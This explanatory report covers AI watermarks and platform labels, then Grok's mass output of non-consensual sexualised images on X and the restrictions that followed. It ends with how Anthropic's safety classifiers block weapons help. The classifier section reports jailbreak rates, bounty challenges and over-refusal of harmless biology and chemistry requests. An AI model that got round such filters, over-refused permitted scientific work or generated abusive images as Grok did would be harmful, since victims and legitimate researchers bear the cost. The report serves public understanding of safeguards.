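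In a small tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. For each round, the key and the last four tokens (words or parts of words) determine whether a candidate scores 0 or 1. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. After three rounds, one word remains. To check a passage, the detector recalculates the words' scores, which should be higher on average if the passage carries the watermark.

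No word consistently gets higher scores. If "grey" is twice as likely as "overcast", it enters the tournament twice as often and, averaged over many contexts, wins twice as often. Putting more than two candidates in each match makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

Google tested the gentler version of the watermark on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not. It found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). People who compared answers side by side in a separate study didn't see a difference in quality either.

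This is good evidence that the watermark makes responses very little worse for ordinary users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, as OpenAI's flattering model showed, but an experiment of this size can detect small changes. If users rated 1% of the responses and half of those had a watermark, the test could detect a difference of less than one percentage point. It could still miss a loss of quality that matters only to a few users, such as novelists. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that the watermark makes responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

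Some writers object to watermarking text on principle. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a tool should not sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. The critics are right that a watermark affects word choice, but the model would have chosen among those words at random anyway. Their objection is stronger against methods that change how likely each word is.

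The commercial cost of a watermark could be larger than its effect on quality. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka writes that OpenAI shelved a text watermark in 2024 after internal research found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would use the product less if it had a watermark. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a rule that also binds their competitors.

### How reliable detection is in practice

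OpenAI announced a text watermark on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

As Rijo's title indicates, fairly modest editing removes much of the signal, and so do rewording and translation. The watermark will mostly catch people who paste text unchanged, so it is much less useful against a careful propagandist, who can also use a model that doesn't mark its output.

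Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for accusing someone of cheating, because copying may be rare. If a university checked 10,000 short passages and students had copied 100 of them from ChatGPT, the detector would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 99. The university could require stronger evidence before flagging a passage, but it would then miss more of the copied ones.

Even a correct flag doesn't prove that Claude wrote a text, because Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognize text from ChatGPT. A teacher who wanted to rule out AI would have to check with every company, and would still miss text from models without watermarks.

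Outsiders have trouble even confirming that a company uses a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. Ten versions of a published test found nothing in a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test then found an unusual pattern of word choices that was absent from two Claude models not yet marked. But the first model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned result was inconclusive. After Anthropic marked the other two models, a similar pattern appeared in one of them, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. Regulators who want a firm answer will need access to the companies' detectors.

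### How often platforms show a label

A mark that software can read doesn't help viewers until a platform displays it. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

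Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column is a calculation of how much a missing label should reassure a viewer, assuming that AI made 20% of posted images and that platforms never label a real image as AI-generated.

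| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 18% |

On Instagram, a missing label would therefore reduce the chance that an image is AI-generated by only two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. The real figures could be worse, because Indicator used tools from companies that have promised to help identify AI content, while someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark.

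Some of the failures look easy to fix. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the content from OpenAI's models, whereas Meta didn't seem to be adding C2PA records to the output of its own AI website. In the first audit, an Adobe executive who works on C2PA said that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Wider use of C2PA won't help viewers much if platforms keep doing this.

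Even when a label appears, users may pay it little attention. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content over 29 days in October 2024. They interacted with the label on nearly 6 million pieces, less than 2% as many. Few people looked for more information, though they may have read the label without tapping it.

### Do labels change what people believe?

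A label's effect depends on what it is attached to. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments shifted support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference.

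That result is fairly precise. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the argument's effect. People also noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

But the word "expert" may have made the AI sound more credible, and few people held strong views on the policies. Other studies reach different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human.

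Labels have clearer effects on news and pictures. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of headlines' accuracy and people's willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points, while a label saying "false" lowered them by 9.33. In the two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and intentions to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. A reduction of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 40th percentile of belief.

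This difference makes sense because the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas an image of a flood is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. Labels should therefore have the largest effect where people treat the content as a record of something that happened.

A fake video can still influence people who know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments, published in January 2026, in which people watched a fake video of someone admitting to a crime or a moral transgression. A specific warning that the video was fake weakened its effect, but the video still influenced judgements of the person's guilt, even among viewers who said they believed the warning. A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found that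 also giving viewers reasons to distrust the witness shown in a fake video didn't make the warning work better.

A label can do even less about sexualised images of real people, because the harm to the person pictured doesn't depend on anyone believing the image is real.

All these experiments surveyed people soon after they saw the content, so they don't show whether labels reduce real sharing, change votes or protect anyone from fraud.

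### Doubt about true content and trust in unlabelled fakes

People partly treat "AI-generated" as if it meant "false". In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, the label reduced belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether humans or AI had written them. A platform that mislabels a journalist's work could therefore damage the work's credibility.

The label seems to have this effect because people assume AI did everything. In the second experiment, it had the same effect when participants first read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they got no explanation, but not when they first read that AI had only improved the wording or had written a first draft. A more specific label could prevent much of the unwarranted distrust, but platforms would need to know how someone had used AI.

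People who disclose using AI can also lose other people's trust, as happened in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). A small business that labels its AI-made pictures may look worse than a competitor that hides its use of AI. Voluntary labels therefore tend to penalise honest users, which is an argument for automatic marking.

Conversely, people may trust unlabelled content too much. When warnings appear on only some false stories, the rest seem more credible, which fact-checking researchers call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

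AI labels can lead people to believe some false claims and doubt some true ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images. However, participants also became more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. They treated the label as a test of whether the claim was true, although it only shows that the image was AI-generated.

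A label warning that a post may be deceptive would address the danger more directly than one that only mentions AI. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that such warnings are also better at discouraging people from sharing misleading posts. But somebody has to judge whether each post is misleading, which is slower and more contentious than reading a watermark.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the main legal duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form. Organizations that use AI to publish deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, must label them visibly. The article also covers notices that tell people they are talking to an AI. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

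Providers had until 2 December 2026 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists watermarks for its older models too, though some of these may not apply them reliably when developers change certain settings. Anthropic marks text worldwide, whereas OpenAI chose to mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU at first and lets software developers elsewhere opt in.

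A code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organizations, including Anthropic and Google, had signed it by mid-August. Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, supported transparency but worried about additional regulatory complexity.

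The code should increase the number of marked images, but it may do less about the failures that Indicator found. Article 50 applies to those who provide AI systems and those who use them to publish content. A social network that only hosts other people's images is neither, so Article 50 does not require it to display a valid C2PA record.

### A right to know

Supporters of labels can appeal to a right to know, without showing that labels change beliefs. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (statement reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *European Commission published the final Code of Practice*, 2026). A vegetarian is entitled to know that a soup contains meat stock, even if they would enjoy it just as much. Likewise, a reader may care whether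 a letter of condolence or a restaurant review was written by a person, however good the text is.

On this view, Gallegos and colleagues' result is close to ideal, because nearly everyone who saw the AI label learned who had written the argument, and they still judged it on its merits. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that labels would probably improve transparency but that limiting persuasion shouldn't be the main reason to require them. The public also seems to want labels. A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's American participants favoured labelling AI-generated content.

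But a right to know requires labels that people understand correctly. A label misinforms readers if they conclude that AI wrote the whole story when it only tidied the reporter's sentences. Supporters of that right therefore have as much reason as anyone to want labels that specify what the AI did.

Readers also need a way to check content for these marks. Anyone can do this for a picture by uploading it to OpenAI's or Anthropic's public tools. For text, both companies limit their detectors to approved users, such as researchers, and Anthropic also gives access to fact-checkers and educational organizations. OpenAI says it restricts access because its detector could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Opening the text detectors to everyone would let readers exercise the right that the law is supposed to serve, but it would also let any teacher or employer accuse someone based on a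 single flag.

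## Grok's limits on sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok publicly posted millions of sexualised images within days, and X then restricted the feature in steps. This sequence is close to a natural experiment, and because the images were public, outsiders could estimate a misuse rate without the company's help. Their counts suggest that the restrictions greatly reduced the abuse on X but didn't end it. Outsiders know much less about what happened on Grok's separate app and website.

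### From the editing feature to the ban

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the owner of X at the time, gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit pictures. Anyone on X could already address Grok in a public conversation. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to require finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, an abuser could do all of this with one public reply to a woman's photograph, where she and her followers would see the result.

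Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The table shows what followed. Its image counts come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The 3% in the last row comes from Fontana and colleagues.

| Date | What changed | What outsiders found next |
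|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | xAI adds picture editing to Grok | 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December |
| 31 December | Musk posts the bikini picture | More than 4.4 million images in nine days |
| 8 January 2026 | X limits image generation by Grok's public account to paying users | Significantly fewer images, but no published total |
| 14 January | X says nobody can use the account to show real people in revealing clothing | The account ignores most requests for bikinis; the app and website still make sexual images |
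| 6 February | Creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent becomes illegal in the UK | About 3% of Grok's public image conversations produce a non-consensual sexual image (19 February to 27 March) |

X also announced a location block to stop users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

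At first, X put the responsibility on users, warning that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok's account had posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer had found. When X announced the ban in mid-January, it said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI responded to the Times' request for comment.

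### How many images were sexualised

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over about 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. CCDH judged that 101 of these probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

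With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points (at 95% confidence), or roughly 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. These margins don't cover mistakes about a person's age or disagreement about what counts as sexualised.

CCDH's definition was broad enough to include anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would have counted. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked some of the results by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people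 in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43%, close to Conger and colleagues' 41%. Both analyses show abuse on an enormous scale, so that finding doesn't depend on CCDH, which readers might suspect of bias against Musk because he has sued it over its earlier research on X.

The estimates for children agree less well. AI Forensics examined the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is about 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, and would imply roughly 7,000 images over CCDH's period. AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January, before the surge ended, and the 30 images didn't include boys. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each group judged age, which is hard to judge from a picture.

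None of these counts establishes whether the people shown had consented. The best evidence on consent comes from a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who analysed about 500 posts by people prompting Grok. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors.

### Did the restrictions hold?

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made the most careful measurement after the restrictions. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they repeatedly sampled Grok's latest public replies and collected about 2 million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model compared the pictures before and after editing and flagged 2,643 conversations as cases where a user had asked for a non-consensual sexual image and Grok had complied. About 1,500 remained after human annotation, or 3% of the image conversations.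 Such images appeared throughout the five weeks.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because the model couldn't retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations. Users or X may have deleted them, and deleted pictures may well have been worse than average. If all the missing pictures were abusive, the share would be just under 6%.

The 41% and 3% figures measure different things. The Times counted sexualised images of women, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where someone had asked for a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. The different definitions could explain the whole gap only if more than nine in ten of the images the Times counted failed the stricter test, which the Trinity College sample makes unlikely. The paywall had also reduced the total number of images, so the number of abusive images probably fell by even more than their share did.

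Still, the Delft sample contained about 40 abusive conversations a day, and it captured only part of Grok's activity. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

It's also unclear how much of the fall the restrictions caused. The craze might have faded without them, and the new British offence may have deterred some people. Grok's app and website could have served as a comparison group, because the January restrictions didn't cover them, but only xAI has the figures. If sexual requests fell there too, fading interest would be a likely explanation, whereas a rise would suggest that users had moved there from the public account.

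The other checks show that failures continued, but not how common they were. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported in January that the app still undressed real people. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones WIRED had found.

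### What each restriction could do

A paywall makes abuse cost money and links each request to a payment, which could help the police or a victim's lawyer identify the person responsible. It does little to stop someone who is willing to pay. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz (2026), who audited 43 incidents and argues that X's paywall made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. This is a fair criticism of leaving the feature open to subscribers, but the drop in images suggests that many of the people making them wouldn't pay to continue.

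A filter can refuse a request or block the finished picture. The main difficulty is that a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit. X's rule avoids this problem by applying to all edits of real people in revealing clothing, with or without their consent. The drawback is over-refusal, since the rule presumably also stops people from editing their own holiday photographs or making an advertisement with a swimwear model who has consented. Nobody has published how often this happens.

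The rule also requires a boundary between revealing and ordinary clothing. Conger and colleagues found that, after the ban, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting outfits. Of the abusive conversations in the Delft sample, 60% included requests for more revealing clothing and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity (some involved both). A filter that detected only nudity would therefore miss many images that people experience as abuse.

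A location block depends on where the user is, so it could stop someone in Britain from making an illegal image of a neighbour, but it wouldn't protect that neighbour from a user in a country without such a law. Users can also get around the block with a VPN.

By the time an image is removed, other people may have seen or copied it. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit, from 2024, in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X and saw none removed within three weeks. Copyright complaints led to fast removals, so X could evidently act quickly but protected copyright owners more effectively than the people in the images.

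Other large AI companies already had stricter filters when the surge began, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a legal complaint that accuses xAI of omitting "industry-standard guardrails". Sending the same requests to several image tools and counting the failures would give a much better comparison. The setting also matters because people usually use ChatGPT in private. If its filter fails, the user still has to publish the image, whereas Grok's public account publishes it automatically.

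### Regulators and courts

X changed its rules while under pressure from several governments. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI, and X banned the edits (Common Sense Media, 2026). Some countries banned Grok altogether. The timing suggests that the threat of punishment influenced X well before any regulator reached a decision, although public anger alone could have been enough.

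Decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator is still gathering evidence and has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. In February and March, Ofcom tested Grok on X using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

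Britain's Online Safety Act also covers X more fully than the standalone Grok app. Ofcom can investigate how X dealt with illegal images that users shared with each other. But Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act doesn't generally cover what a chatbot makes for one person in private. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI the same day.

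The European Commission opened its case on 26 January to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The case was still pending in early December. EU law requires very large platforms to report on such risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

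After British MP Jess Asato criticised Musk and Grok, users prompted the chatbot to make sexualised images of her. In June 2026 she sued xAI for misuse of private information and breach of data-protection law, and in July she asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible, whereas X initially blamed the users.

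An order that protected only Asato could be awkward to carry out because Grok would have to recognise her in any photograph, whereas a filter that covers everyone doesn't have to identify the person pictured.

### Did the abuse move to "nudify" apps?

People whom Grok refuses can turn to "nudify" websites, which generate fake nudes. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that the ten most popular sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including over 6 million from the EU. These sites were therefore still widely used nine months after X's ban.

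One month's traffic can't show whether former Grok users contributed to it. Testing this would require monthly figures from before the surge until after the ban, ideally by country. A jump in visits after 14 January would be evidence that users had moved from Grok to these sites, and a drop in early January would suggest that Grok had been taking users from them.

Displacement to dedicated nudify sites was probably only partial. Grok's daily image output rose about fourteenfold when Musk drew attention to the feature, although those sites were already available. Many users probably joined in because it was free, easy and popular, and probably didn't look for another site once it stopped. Nudify sites also don't post their pictures under the victim's photograph, so even a user who switches may humiliate her less publicly. But some of the most determined abusers probably did move, and they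 may be the most dangerous to the people they target.

X itself may have made the switch easier. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post on the network that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Marsh says the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X goes far beyond Grok, and that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into how to address it.

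The EU has also banned nudify tools. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell an AI system there for making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures against this use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so it could apply to a general-purpose tool such as the Grok app. Companies that violate it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

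On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten largest nudify sites were still online in the EU, all except one governed by Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to judge the ban, but earlier evidence isn't encouraging. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), cited by Fontana and colleagues, studied three forums where people make such images and found that a new American law had not suppressed activity there.

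Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not fully enforced its existing rules. Her criticism is stronger for X, a large company that regulators can identify and fine, than for nudify sites, which may have no office in the EU and no other business to protect. Against those sites, pressure on the companies that help people find them may achieve more than fines. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of nudify tools.

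## Classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons

Filters against biological and chemical weapons have to classify questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask in the same words. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such filters on their strongest models. In tests, Anthropic's filters stop most attempts to extract dangerous instructions and rarely interrupt ordinary users. But these filters can seriously hinder biologists, and nobody has measured how much they reduce the chance of an attack.

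### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but people can sometimes get round that training with a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model answer anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a second safeguard that Anthropic built for Claude.

Anthropic trains the classifiers from a "constitution", in this case a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many questions and answers for each category. Other software translates and rephrases these examples, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a subject in different forms. Anthropic adds harmless questions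 from contractors to teach the classifiers what not to block. If a new danger emerges, the company can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks Claude's answer while Claude writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. An answer that opens with textbook chemistry and then turns to producing a weapon would therefore break off partway. Users with harmless questions can start reading immediately because the check runs during writing.

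### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by paying outsiders to attack it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a method that gets one answer is much less useful to a novice than one that gets them all.

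None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai's traffic, too much for any company to use it in a product.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

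The 86% overstates how often a typical attack succeeds, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers about 14% of the time, and the prototype classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. In both tests, classifiers cut the rate of harmful answers by about 95%.

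The increase in refusals is more uncertain. The 0.38% figure represents 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The figure also applies only to the list for chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader list, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 people who passed at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

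The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a live product it could fix weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week and has no reason to report a successful method.

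### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced the separate checks with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This version was harder to beat but took 50% more compute to run.

To save compute, they first screen exchanges with a classifier that takes less compute to run, and send only the suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can be oversensitive.

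The final version replaces the cheaper classifier with a probe that reads Claude's activations, the same kind of internal numbers that Kirk and colleagues altered to make a chatbot friendlier. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results:

suspicion score = *w*·*a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Claude has to calculate its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

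The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that one alarming word doesn't stop an answer. When it escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score (weighted 55%) with the separate classifier's (45%). The combined score works better than either alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

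| Design | Computing cost compared with the old design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals per million live queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 730 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 380 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 27.8% | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe first, better classifier second | 3.5% | 5.1 | 500 |

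Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the model itself, down from 23.7%.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table suggests a smaller improvement. The 0.38% came from those 19 conversations, and from a system with a different list of forbidden content. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, it refused 0.073% of live queries. The 0.05% rate is about a third lower, and the two intermediate designs refused even less.

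The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty program found a way to get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. But the bounty testers hadn't found a universal jailbreak for the previous design either, and experts outside the program found one.

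### How many harmless requests the classifiers refuse

A refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals for every million harmless requests, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. The broader list's rate of 1.74% would mean 17,400 refusals, and the prototype's 44% would mean 440,000.

Some of the requests that the classifiers refuse in live traffic are presumably dangerous, but probably very few. If one request in 100,000 came from someone trying to make a weapon, and the classifiers caught every such request, then 10 of the 500 refusals in a million requests would be correct and the other 490 would be mistakes.

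These mistakes are also unevenly distributed, which an average rate doesn't show. The classifiers will almost never block someone who wants help with an email. If 2% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers refused 2.5% of those requests, and an overall rate of 0.38% would mean that they refused 19%.

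Some evidence suggests that false positives fall more heavily on scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. A toxicologist could therefore find a system unusable even if it refuses few harmless requests on average.

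### Blocked biology in the strongest models

Refusal rates also depend on how much a company chooses to block. Seven months after Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the more capable Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a weaker model, Opus 5. The user can still get an answer, so a false positive does less harm than an outright refusal would.

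Anthropic chose a broad filter partly because beneficial and dangerous biology overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can also present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some questions that are very likely harmless. It says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

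In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the list to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model after the change. Students and doctors should notice the difference, but the classifier still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research".

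pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers against the restrictions at launch, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described "a flood of false positives". Neither report shows how much research the filter delayed. Anthropic could estimate this by giving laboratories the same tasks with and without the filter and comparing completion times.

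Anthropic already has a suitable model for such a comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says they are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and vetted organizations can apply for access to Mythos.

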